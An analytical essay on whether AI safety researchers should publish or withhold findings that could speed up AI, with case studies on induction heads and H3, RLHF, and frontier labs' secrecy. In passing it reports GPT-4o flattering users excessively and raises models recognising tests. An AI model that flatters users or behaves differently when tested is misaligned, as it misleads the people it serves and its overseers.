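Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) reported that the policy was binding on all employees. Many people and organisations had praised it, but none had publicly committed to anything similar, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. This set back Conjecture's plan for shared rules that would make it easier for organisations to trust each other.

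The company also said that most of its research had made no meaningful progress on alignment, and that its attempts at coordination had not slowed capability progress relative to safety. It decided to publish faster and accept that some of the results would be "imperfect, sometimes even stupid", though it would still withhold hazardous information. It blamed its slowness on polishing work for funders and fear of embarrassment, not on its secrecy policy.

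Ben Pace, who had thought MIRI's secrecy was bad for building a field, commented on the forum version, *Conjecture* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022). He had earlier advised the team to publish its ideas so that others could evaluate them, and he was glad it had published many of them. He found the team far more competent and focused on alignment than he had expected.

In 2023 a group of anonymous critics was much harsher, judging most of Conjecture's published research low-quality, with unclear hypotheses and selective evidence. They thought all of it combined would fall short of an academic workshop paper. They considered the secrecy policy fairly standard, similar to how hedge funds and classified projects divide up information, but worried that it gave Leahy too much power. Only he could see everything, so employees might not know enough to judge whether the company as a whole was making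 AI more dangerous. The critics also believed Leahy, or a majority of the owners, could overturn the policy.

The critics had particular trouble assessing Conjecture's new plan, "cognitive emulation", which aimed to build AI that reasons in humanlike ways. Conjecture was withholding details because of its policy, and the critics suggested sharing them with a few trusted researchers outside the company. This closely resembled the outside review that Conjecture had promised for publication decisions, but the reviewers would have judged the quality of the research as well as its danger.

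Conjecture called the critique a hit piece, though it agreed that its research output had been weak. One defender thought it unfair to hold preliminary findings to the standard of conference papers, and pointed out that research aimed at rare big successes looks unproductive until one occurs. Outsiders could not settle the matter because they could not see whether the secret work was better than the published work.

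The revised policy was still on Conjecture's website in December 2024, so the policy lasted at least two years on paper. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending, and he joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI. How well the policy worked is unknown, because outsiders can't see which secrets were kept.

### The unilateralist's curse

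A group of careful people may still release a dangerous idea because one member sincerely believes it is safe. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg have analysed this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse. If ten people hold an idea and each independently has a 90% chance of staying silent, the chance that it remains secret is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

An invented example shows why a harmful idea is more likely to be published when more people know it. Suppose that publishing the idea would do one unit of net harm, and that each person who knows it estimates the effect with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. One person will mistakenly think publication beneficial about 16% of the time. With ten people judging independently, at least one will make this mistake about 82% of the time, even though none of them is more reckless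 or a worse judge than the one person was. A researcher who finds that she alone wants to publish should therefore suspect that her own estimate has a large error.

If the holders know about each other, they can compare reasons before anyone acts. They can also agree to follow the majority. With the errors assumed in the example, five people would wrongly publish about 58% of the time if each could act alone, but only about 3% of the time if they needed a majority. If the holders can't talk, each can demand a larger expected benefit before publishing. In the example, ten holders would each need to expect a benefit of about 1.1 units to reduce the group's risk of wrongly publishing to 16%.

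So a researcher should give real weight to colleagues who think an idea dangerous, even if their arguments do not persuade her, but she should not give each of them a veto. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg note that the curse also works in reverse when anyone can block an action, because the person most opposed to it then decides. If each of ten colleagues has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a beneficial idea dangerous, and all ten have to approve it, the idea will stay unpublished 65% of the time.

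Conjecture required agreement from every member of a project and from a strong majority of outside reviewers. This protected well against rash publication, but on a large project one overcautious member could hold back useful work indefinitely.

Deferring to colleagues helps less if they all learned to worry from the same few essays, because their errors will be similar. Each extra adviser may also leak the idea. Deference also restrains only the people who practise it. If nine safety researchers defer to one another and the tenth person with the idea works for a company that doesn't share their fears, the nine gain some time at most.

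### A network across organisations

In 2023, Nate Soares argued that even mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, might have to become private. He had often praised this research and still supported it, but he thought it plausible that understanding AI systems better would help people make them significantly more capable. He encouraged researchers whose work reached that point to keep it private.

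He did not ask the whole field to close immediately. He guessed that it was not yet near any insight that would greatly increase capability, and he wanted it to grow, which secrecy would hinder. But he expected that if interpretability ever succeeded well enough to matter for safety, it would produce serious capability insights first, so researchers would need to go private before then. He also thought it was much more important to close research aimed directly at capability.

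Soares was most enthusiastic about a network of people from different organisations who would share their understanding freely with each other and commit not to use it to advance capability. This would be more open than MIRI's 2018 arrangement and avoid some of its drawbacks, since people outside any one institute could check the work. One commenter suggested building the network with nondisclosure agreements, central lists of trusted people, common security levels and perhaps a forum off the public internet.

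A network like this would have to be small or extremely disciplined. If each of 200 members had a 99% chance of never leaking anything, the chance that nothing leaked would be only 13%. A promise not to use an insight is also harder to keep than a promise not to repeat it. A researcher who has learned how neural networks store facts will probably think differently about how to train them, whether she means to or not.

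The main reply was that interpretability is partly a matter of software tools, which improve when thousands of people use them, so closing the field would do more harm than delaying a few insights. Another commenter feared that if only the worried researchers stopped sharing, the fastest progress would come from people who believe that more capable AI will automatically be aligned. Others doubted that there was much to hide. One knew of only two papers in which interpretability had improved language models, both from the same laboratory, but added that interpretability might become a more attractive source of ideas as larger models made trial and error expensive.

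Soares accepted the trade-off and left individual researchers to judge it. His proposal is a reasonable plan for later, but it depends on someone noticing when the time has come. The researchers making the discoveries are best placed to notice, and they would lose recognition if access to their work were restricted.

### Stopping publication altogether

In 2024, alignment researcher Tamsin Leake went much further, arguing that almost any idea about AI could be an exfohazard and that such ideas should stay in private conversations between trusted alignment researchers. She thought public forums like LessWrong should teach people to reason better, which might lead some of them to stop working on capabilities.

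Her main argument was about who would use the ideas. Capability researchers far outnumber alignment researchers and have far more money and computing power. She also thought alignment researchers were less likely to need outside ideas, because the clear thinking that draws people to alignment helps them find ideas themselves. She believed aligned designs are fragile, so a developer who copies one with a few changes may build something dangerous.

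Leake rejected the excuse that spreading an idea is fine because it is already public. If an idea has spread 85% of the way, she wrote, nobody should help it reach 87%. She also rejected the excuse that one person's idea will have little effect, because small harms add up and an idea should be judged by whether it helps alignment more than capability.

She admitted that there was no infrastructure for sharing ideas privately. She advised people to keep their ideas to themselves until somebody built it or, if that was too hard, to stop thinking about AI and play a computer game instead. Under her proposal, a newcomer who knows no trusted researchers would share ideas with no one.

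An alignment researcher who sympathised with caution replied that Leake greatly underestimated how hard it is to help capability. Most published papers on AI contribute nothing to progress. Developers already have more ideas than they can try, but don't know which ones work. They are committed to their own ideas and generally ignore new ones unless these have strong experimental evidence or the backing of a respected researcher. The alignment researcher also thought that fear was already stopping people from saying useful things about alignment, and that it did even more damage when it stopped them from thinking about capability at all.

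A second researcher agreed and added that people outside the leading companies easily overestimate how new their insights are. If they are too frightened to test an idea, they never find out that it fails. This researcher still advised caution with results such as a simple trick that speeds up training and has held up in small or medium-sized experiments.

The replies are convincing about untested ideas, at least for 2024. They may be less so now that AI agents can run experiments, because a developer who can test ideas easily has more use for a long list of them. Leake's weakest point is her claim that the size of an effect hardly matters, which rules out accepting a tiny gain in capability for a large gain in safety. She thought such cases almost never occur, but gave no evidence for this.

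### Other people's judgments of danger

Trusted sharing can fail when the listener does not believe the secret is dangerous. Suppose Alice tells Ben about an idea that frightens her, and Ben finds it trivial. He might feel free to post publicly about why it is harmless. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* proposes that he keep quiet anyway.

The argument is about what happens if everyone behaves like Ben. Alignment researchers have very different ideas of how AI might cause a catastrophe, and most of them probably think the correct one is wrong. If each researcher shares whatever seems harmless to them, the dangerous ideas will get out too. Or they will learn to confide only in people who already agree with them, and lose everyone else's criticism.

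The rule allows Ben to discuss an idea if he already knew it or later finds it by himself. Without this exception, a stranger could forbid him from mentioning birds by declaring them dangerous. Alice risks little by confiding in Ben, because he is no more likely to spread the idea than if she had said nothing. The protection is imperfect, since her remark may steer his research towards the idea and leave him sincerely believing that he found it independently.

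A commenter objected that the rule gave any worried person a veto. If Bob thought Alice's research was dangerous, Ben would have to keep quiet about it even if Alice was happy for him to talk, and some people think almost everything is dangerous. Others explained that only the person who told Ben the idea could require him to keep it secret. The commenter accepted this version but thought it added little to the ordinary duty to respect a confidence. In its clearest form, the rule requires Ben to keep quiet until he would have learned the idea without Alice.

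This removes most of the veto, though a determined, worried researcher could still keep some of it. She could warn ten colleagues in confidence about an idea they would all have reached within a year, and each would then have to stay silent about it until a date none of them could know. Before agreeing to hear a secret, a colleague can protect himself by asking roughly what it is about and how long he would have to keep it.

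### Waiting for someone else to publish

Another alignment researcher, who was interested in how theories of the brain might lead to advanced AI, suggested asking of any idea with both safety and capability uses whether capability researchers would find and publish it anyway before AI transforms the world. If so, the finder can keep it private and work on something else until they do. She can then build on the idea openly without having sped up its publication. If it turns out to be wrong, she has wasted little time on it.

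An obvious objection is that the test favours silence where silence may achieve least. The test is still sensible when the researcher has equally valuable work to do in the meantime, because she then loses very little by waiting. It is less useful for an idea that nobody else is likely to find, where silence could gain much more time but would have no natural end.

Waiting can also leave too little time for safety work. Suppose others will publish an idea in 18 months, the safety research based on it takes two years, and dangerous AI is three years away. A researcher who waits for the idea to be published will finish six months too late. She could avoid this by starting the safety research now with a few people she trusts, and publishing the results once the idea is public.

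## Publishing unless a result clearly speeds up AI

Many alignment researchers publish a result unless it clearly does more for capability than for safety. They think a small field with a hard problem needs all the help it can get. Others treat silence as the safe choice and keep an idea private until someone else publishes it.

People have argued most about whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares called for keeping the field's most dangerous findings private. In April 2023 the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan published a framework that favors publishing by default, with exceptions.

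### Which interpretability results to release

Hobbhahn and Chan think solving alignment will probably take many people, and those people cannot build on work they have not seen. Publication also lets people without connections join the field, and researchers check their results more carefully when they expect others to read them. Interpretability is less speculative than most alignment research, so conference papers about it can reach scientists who have never thought about alignment.

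They also describe three ways an interpretability finding could raise capability. It could improve a model directly, though they knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. It could give a developer an idea for a new design, and they knew of two cases of this. Or it could become an everyday development tool. For example, a developer who could check whether a network had learned a particular concept would find out sooner whether a change to its training had worked.

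This short record did not reassure them much, because interpretability had done little for safety either, and they expected its usefulness for safety and capabilities to grow together. One colleague they consulted thought alignment would require understanding networks well enough to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand. Anyone who understood networks that well could probably improve them enormously. Another colleague, Stephen Casper, pointed out that most existing methods of making networks more interpretable made them worse at their tasks.

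Hobbhahn and Chan sort results mainly by how fundamental they are. Further evidence for a known finding and the discovery of one more circuit (a group of connected parts of a network that performs one function) both carry very little risk. Methods that only detect something, such as probing a network's internal activity for signs of a concept, also seem fairly safe. The case for delaying publication is stronger for foundational insights, because they can change how developers design and train every model.

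Their example is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. A technique for separating the concepts afterwards would mostly help people interpret the network. A fundamental explanation of superposition would help much more, but it might also reduce the computation language models need by a factor of ten.

Hobbhahn and Chan conclude that there is no general answer to whether researchers should publish. The insights most worth sharing are often the most dangerous, and it is hard to predict what an idea will lead to. A few results probably account for most of the good and most of the harm, so someone who has published five minor findings without trouble has learned little about whether to publish a major one. Even a capability gain might be welcome if it came from understanding networks, because the resulting models might be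 easier to inspect than models improved by scale and trial and error. But Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that developers would soon tinker with such models until nobody understood them again.

So they suggest choosing an audience for each result. The smallest is a few trusted people who receive a private document. Next come readers of alignment forums, then anyone who reads preprints, and finally a conference's large and varied audience. Results that could greatly advance capabilities should go to the trusted few first, while harmless ones can go out widely. Results can still spread beyond their intended audience. For example, Neel Nanda's study of "grokking", in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its examples, spread through academia because a Twitter thread about it became popular.

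Nanda thought the choice of project mattered more than the decision to publish. If publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. Casper agreed that it was often best to avoid such work. Nanda also told beginners to stop worrying, because an unsupervised first project is very unlikely to produce a capability insight. This is sensible advice for beginners, but experienced researchers cannot always tell in advance which projects are safe. The two cases that Hobbhahn and Chan knew of both came from a finding that looked purely explanatory.

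### Induction heads

The finding concerned induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They hoped that understanding the internal structure of language models would help people anticipate safety problems in more powerful models.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. After the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" earlier. The mechanism needs two attention heads, which are components that fetch information from earlier tokens. The first head attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries a record of "cat". The second head matches the current token, "cat", to that record and copies "sat" into the prediction. This works for any pair of tokens,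 even random ones that never appeared together in training.

Induction heads may explain much of what makes language models adaptable. Models pick up patterns in a text as they read it, which researchers call in-context learning. This lets them predict later tokens better than earlier ones and learn a new task from a few examples given by a user. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and found that induction heads formed just as in-context learning sharply improved. When they disabled the heads in small models, in-context learning greatly decreased. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

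Although none of this showed how to build a better model, it suggested what a model would need to be able to do to work without attention, and some researchers were trying to build such models.

### From induction heads to H3

Nearly all language models in 2022 were transformers, networks built around attention. A transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. A state space model instead keeps a running summary of the text so far. Its computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but state space models were worse at language than transformers.

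To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, borrowed two miniature tasks from the research on induction heads. In the induction task, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then another "a", and should answer "2". They tested small networks with two layers, including their own new design, H3:

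| Network | Induction task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular event and comparing tokens across a sequence. They designed H3 to supply both. Its central formula is

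output = *Q* ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(*K*) ⊙ *V*)

where *Q*, *K* and *V* are three transformed copies of the input, ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and the two SSMs are state space models that serve as memories. In the recall example, SSM_shift remembers the previous token. When that token is "a", the inner multiplication lets the current token, "2", pass into SSM_diag, which stores it. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication releases the "2".

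The design also worked on ordinary text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Among models with 125 million parameters (adjustable numbers), H3 scored 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 and 24.9 for the two older state space models. A hybrid that kept two layers of attention and used H3 for the rest scored 19.6, better than the transformer. Hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters did at least as well as transformers of similar size on most of the language tasks the team tried. One with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer.

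### How much did H3 matter?

H3 is the clearest example of what people who favour secrecy fear. Anthropic's team published a safety-motivated finding in March 2022, and by the end of December other researchers had used it to design a more efficient language model. The second case Hobbhahn and Chan knew of was Hyena, a model that kept H3's overall design and replaced one component.

The influence continued with *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), which simplified H3's design and again used the induction task to work out what was still missing. Earlier state space models updated their summary by the same rule whatever they were reading, whereas Mamba lets the current token affect what the model keeps and forgets. It solved the induction task on sequences of more than a million tokens, and a version with about three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size on ordinary language.

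In 2023 an alignment researcher argued that H3 should hardly change anyone's mind, because no capability advance credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew. That was reasonable then, but it is hard to defend now because NVIDIA has since built large models that combine Mamba layers with attention. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports up to 3.3 times the text-processing speed of competing models with equal or better accuracy. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that is up to about six times as fast as leading public models and roughly as accurate. NVIDIA recommends it for AI agents that work alone for long periods.

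The architecture family clearly mattered, but interpretability's contribution to it may have been negligible. Fu and colleagues took associative recall from a 2016 paper on neural networks, so a test that exposed the same weakness was available long before anyone had described induction heads. The older models failed that test too, though less dramatically than they failed the induction task.

A less discussed result in the H3 paper is that adding two attention layers to Gated State Spaces lowered its perplexity from 24.0 to 19.8, almost as good as the H3 hybrid's 19.6. The attention layers presumably supplied the ability to recall that Gated State Spaces lacked. NVIDIA's models also contain attention layers, so they may depend much less on the lesson from induction heads than a pure state space model would.

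Much of the speed also came from other sources. State space models already processed long texts efficiently, and the H3 team wrote a faster algorithm for running them that did not draw on interpretability. NVIDIA combined several other techniques in its largest model, which uses only 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters at a time. Nobody can attribute the whole sixfold gain to Mamba layers, much less to induction heads.

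The influence was therefore real but probably small. Researchers were already trying to make state space models work for language, and would eventually have noticed that these models could not recall earlier text. If Anthropic had kept its finding secret, Mamba might have arrived somewhat later, but interpretability researchers would have lost one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models.

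### Training on human feedback

Casper thought the debate about interpretability overlooked a much bigger example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model then learns to give answers that the second rates highly. Safety researchers, many of them at OpenAI, developed it to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula. It also proved very good at making a language model behave like a helpful assistant, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

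Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He defended this work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), two months after ChatGPT appeared. He had always expected RLHF to fail for very capable systems, because people cannot reliably judge actions they do not understand. But he thought researchers had to build the simple method before they could study its failures or persuade anyone to work on better methods. Some proposed successors, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same techniques.

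Christiano estimated that his work on RLHF and early language models brought AI forward by a few days. He guessed that this work placed him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten, and that it had made progress a few tenths of a percent faster during those years. The two estimates of the speedup are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

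His main reason was that other developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became commercially important. He also thought they could have done nearly as well by training models to imitate good conversations. He believed ChatGPT caused a sensation mostly because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since 2020. People would have noticed soon without it, he thought, perhaps with the next big model. And if safety researchers had kept AI clumsy for longer, companies might have invested less at first and then rushed in when they discovered what the models could do.

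One critic objected strongly in the comments. ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic thought this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic also doubted that others would have developed RLHF soon. Among companies focused on capability, only Anthropic had its own version, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

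The critic also pointed out a tension in the defence. People who worked on RLHF had called it valuable because nobody else was likely to do it, and now they said it had done little harm because somebody else would have. Christiano replied that he had always expected others to get there eventually, and that starting early let researchers move on to the next problem sooner. This answer is consistent, but it implies that the benefit was limited as well as the harm. If RLHF was coming anyway, the early work gave safety researchers only a head start, which they needed to use well.

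Microsoft launched Bing's chatbot in early 2023, and it behaved so erratically that the critic considered it commercially useless. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, its behavior was evidence that imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF. But another commenter blamed bad training data, because older models trained without RLHF did not share some of its faults.

The two sides' estimates were closer than their arguments had sounded. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer, and the critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Both figures are guesses and cover the whole product, including its interface and publicity. The critic worried at least as much about the number of companies that had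 joined the race, which might make AI harder to regulate.

RLHF is strong evidence that a safety method can make AI much more useful. It is weaker evidence for keeping papers secret, because OpenAI employed many of the method's inventors and could have used it to build ChatGPT without publishing it. To keep OpenAI from using the method, the researchers would have had to not work on the idea at all or develop it somewhere else.

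### Sharing what language models can do

Christiano also argued for publishing what existing models can and cannot do. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he supported ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities, and wanted it to share its test tasks, results and frank descriptions of models' strengths and weaknesses. He would even have shared small improvements in the design of agents (programs that use a language model to carry out a task step by step) where these were hard to separate from the results.

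He thought ignorance of what models can do was itself a major danger. A company that underestimates its model may guard it too loosely or wrongly assume that it cannot recognise a test. Governments are more likely to act on demonstrated dangers. Developers work with the models every day and already have a good sense of their abilities, so published tests mostly inform everybody else. He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent, and that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

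Part of his reason for thinking the cost small was that faster progress now can mean slower progress later. Early investment uses up the easy improvements. If better agents brought AI forward by one day now, he guessed, about half a day would come back later. He also valued a later day at roughly two present ones for technical safety research, because researchers would by then have more dangerous systems to study. On these numbers, one day of acceleration has a net value of

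−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0

present days. He was open to estimates between 0 and 0.9 for the share of a day that comes back, which would put the result anywhere from −1 to +0.8. Since even the sign was uncertain, he advised against speeding up agents on purpose.

His case for sharing therefore rests mainly on what outsiders would learn. That argument is persuasive for test results, which can alert a regulator to a danger while giving a developer little idea of how to build a stronger model. It is less persuasive for publishing the tests themselves, since developers can then train a model to pass them. Hobbhahn and Chan had the same worry about tests for deception and recommended keeping some in reserve.

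### Which field gains more

People who favour closure reply with Leake's point that capability researchers far outnumber safety researchers and are better funded. They add that capability is the easier problem, so capability researchers will get more out of a finding that both groups can read. A commenter in the discussion of H3 made this argument against most interpretability research, and noted that researchers had used interpretability in more attempts to improve capability than to improve alignment.

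Recent evidence gives this reply some support. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) lists several cases in which interpretability led to better models. Besides H3, these include a 2013 image classifier designed using a new way of seeing what a network responds to, and a later improvement to transformers that process images. He also says that close study of how transformers represent each word's position helped make very long inputs possible, though he counts this as interpretability only in a broad sense.

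Potts, who is enthusiastic about the field, could not name a comparable success in safety. When OpenAI's model GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing its training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to a mechanism inside the network. By 2025, open interpretability research had produced modest capability gains, but its safety benefit was still largely a hope.

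He recommended that the field make more concrete improvements to models and "diversify away from AI safety". This would probably attract talent, but it would also make Soares's worry more pressing. Nanda had said in 2023 that he would be sad if improving models became the way to gain status in interpretability.

Plenty of current work still aims at understanding for its own sake. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved that in a simplified transformer, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the input length. This result probably has only slight capability value. A developer might take it as a reason to begin training on short texts, but developers already have other reasons to add very long texts late in training, as NVIDIA did with its largest model.

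The argument from numbers is also flawed because it considers only how many people use a finding, not how much each field speeds up. Suppose there are 300 safety researchers and 30,000 capability researchers, and a finding makes anyone who uses it 2% more productive. If half of the safety researchers (150 people) and 1% of the capability researchers (300 people) use it, safety research becomes 1% faster and capability research only 0.02% faster. Anyone who judges research by differential progress should want to publish this finding, even though most of its users work on capability.

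A commenter also questioned what follows from capability being the easier problem. If a problem can be solved in many ways, learning one more may hardly help, but if nobody has found any, a single workable approach is extremely valuable.

The outcome of the example changes if the insight is foundational and half of each field can use it. Both fields become 1% faster, so powerful AI arrives correspondingly sooner. Safety researchers complete the same amount of work before it arrives, but they have less of the serial time that Soares thinks alignment needs, which makes publication a net loss. Hobbhahn and Chan would also show this kind of insight to a few trusted people first.

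## Using a result inside the company without publishing it

A company that trains frontier models can hide a capability insight from everyone else and still use it in its own products. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have kept methods private in this way, and Anthropic and OpenAI have given safety as a reason. This is a much weaker restriction than MIRI's, because the company still uses the idea to build more powerful AI.

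### Anthropic's rule of 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three areas. Capabilities research makes models generally better at tasks, for instance by making language models more efficient. Alignment capabilities research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science checks how well those methods work and tries to understand what happens inside a model. Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities, even when it kept the methods to itself. This fits Bostrom's point that showing something is possible helps anyone who wants to repeat it.

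Anthropic had several reasons for doing capability research. The most worrying behaviour may appear only in models that approach human ability. Some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, work only with large models. Anthropic also expected that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of it. The company therefore needed capability insights to build the models it wanted to study, and it kept them private so that rivals would not benefit from them.

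In 2019, while still at OpenAI, several of the founders worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a language model will improve with more computing power and data. These results helped justify training GPT-3. After OpenAI published them in 2020, every competitor could use them to decide whether to train a larger model.

The rule has a large gap because it depends on how Anthropic classifies a project. Anthropic counts RLHF as alignment capabilities research, though it admits that such techniques are often economically valuable. It counts interpretability as alignment science, so the rule would not have stopped publication of the paper on induction heads that helped other researchers design H3. The rule covers work that aims at capability but does little about safety work that improves capability as a side effect, and safety researchers face the hard decisions in those cases.

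Anthropic also held back the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and used for safety research. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. By March 2023 Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This resembles the advice to keep an idea private until somebody else publishes it. By waiting, Anthropic probably lost the chance to launch the first famous chatbot, and the race that ChatGPT set off may have started some months later as a result.

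In the LessWrong comments on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one reader recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front but not at the very front, so that its research would stay relevant without speeding up the race. Yet Claude seemed to this reader to be ahead of anything the public could use. The reader could reconcile the two only by supposing that other companies had private models at least as good. OpenAI did have one, an early version of GPT-4 that it had trained by August 2022. It released GPT-4 six days after Anthropic's essay appeared.

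### From second-best to the front

Some people thought Anthropic had promised much more than keeping its methods secret. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of their complaint that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models and would not push the frontier. According to the complaint, Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

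The 2023 essay makes no such promise. It states a wish not to speed up progress and describes what Anthropic did with one model. People who had relied on private conversations had nothing in writing to hold the company to, which is a good reason to distrust any company's informal promise of restraint.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now argues openly for being ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that a leading company can do more to move others towards safer practices, though he conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still treats safety techniques and risk analyses as the work to publish.

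Anthropic also still delays some releases. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said the company first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. He thought the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In October Anthropic reported that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so defenders had a useful but short head start.

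A company that delays a model's release prevents customers from using it but can still use the model in its own research, just as it can use an unpublished training method.

### What secrecy changes

Whether secrecy delays dangerous AI depends on which company has the insight. Suppose the leading company needs 36 months to build a dangerous system, its closest rival needs 40, and the insight saves four months for any company that uses it.

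| What happens to the insight | Leader gets there | Rival gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | 36 months | 40 months |
| The leader uses it privately | 32 months | 40 months |
| The rival uses it privately | 36 months | 36 months |
| The finder publishes it | 32 months | 36 months |

If the leader finds the insight and uses it privately, the first dangerous system arrives after 32 months, the same as if the leader had published. Secrecy only widens the leader's lead from four months to eight. If the rival finds the insight and uses it privately, the rival catches up, but the first dangerous system arrives after 36 months, four months later than if the rival had published. Anthropic's refusal to publish was therefore a better safety measure when the company meant to stay behind the frontier than it is now, when it has some of the strongest models in the world.

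The example also assumes that other companies learn nothing, which is optimistic. They can see from a released model what is possible, and they can train their own models on its answers. Employees also change jobs, and an engineer who knows which of ten approaches worked can save a new employer months of experiments without taking any documents. Anthropic's founders, for example, had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI.

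Conjecture's calculation about leaks applies here too. A frontier company can limit who knows each method, but the people who train the models have to know most of them. Amodei asks candidates who join because of a responsible policy to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he has found that those companies then take much more interest in the policy. The job market presumably spreads training methods too, as people move between companies.

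Companies have both safety and commercial reasons to keep a result secret. Matuschak complained in *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the 2023 essay, that the essay never discussed the incentives of the company's founders, funders or employees, who would all face strong pressure to accelerate. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026, which adds to that pressure. Holding back Claude and Mythos is better evidence of concern for safety than keeping methods private, because Anthropic gave up sales to do it.

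### The reasons OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave

OpenAI cited misuse when it released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the computing power, the data and the training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more pressing reason at the time and that he expected safety to become more important.

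This was franker than attributing the whole decision to caution. OpenAI also planned to share more technical details with outsiders, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It published a long account of how GPT-4 performed on tests and the dangers testers had found. Christiano later argued for roughly this division, with more openness about what a model can do than about how to build one.

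Google DeepMind appears to have limited publication mainly for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing current and former researchers, reported that the company was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and requiring scientists to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. Google scientists published that paper in 2017, and competitors later built their own language models on it.

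The newspaper's sources also said that Google DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation against OpenAI. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws. If the sources were right, a policy meant to protect a commercial lead also suppressed safety information, and probably did nothing to slow AI down.

Unlike Anthropic's rule, a six-month embargo ends on a known date. OpenAI has never published the details missing from the GPT-4 report. But a company with a six-month embargo can still use the method during that time, before anyone else sees it, which protects its lead while the method is most valuable.

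### The case for a private lead

A defender of in-house use can accept that it speeds up the leader and argue that the wider lead is worth having. In the example, secrecy gives the leader a lead of eight months over its rival instead of four. A company that cared about safety could spend the extra months on testing and security before building anything more powerful.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) explained the reasoning with rough numbers. If AI had about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic moved quickly, but only 60% if another company did, stopping alone would be a bad bet for Anthropic. So would giving its best methods to those other companies, for the same reason.

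The argument is coherent, but it holds only if the company at some point uses its lead for safety instead of always extending it, and if the company is right that it is more careful than the others. Every company has an interest in believing this about itself, and if several believe it, each will keep its methods private and hurry.

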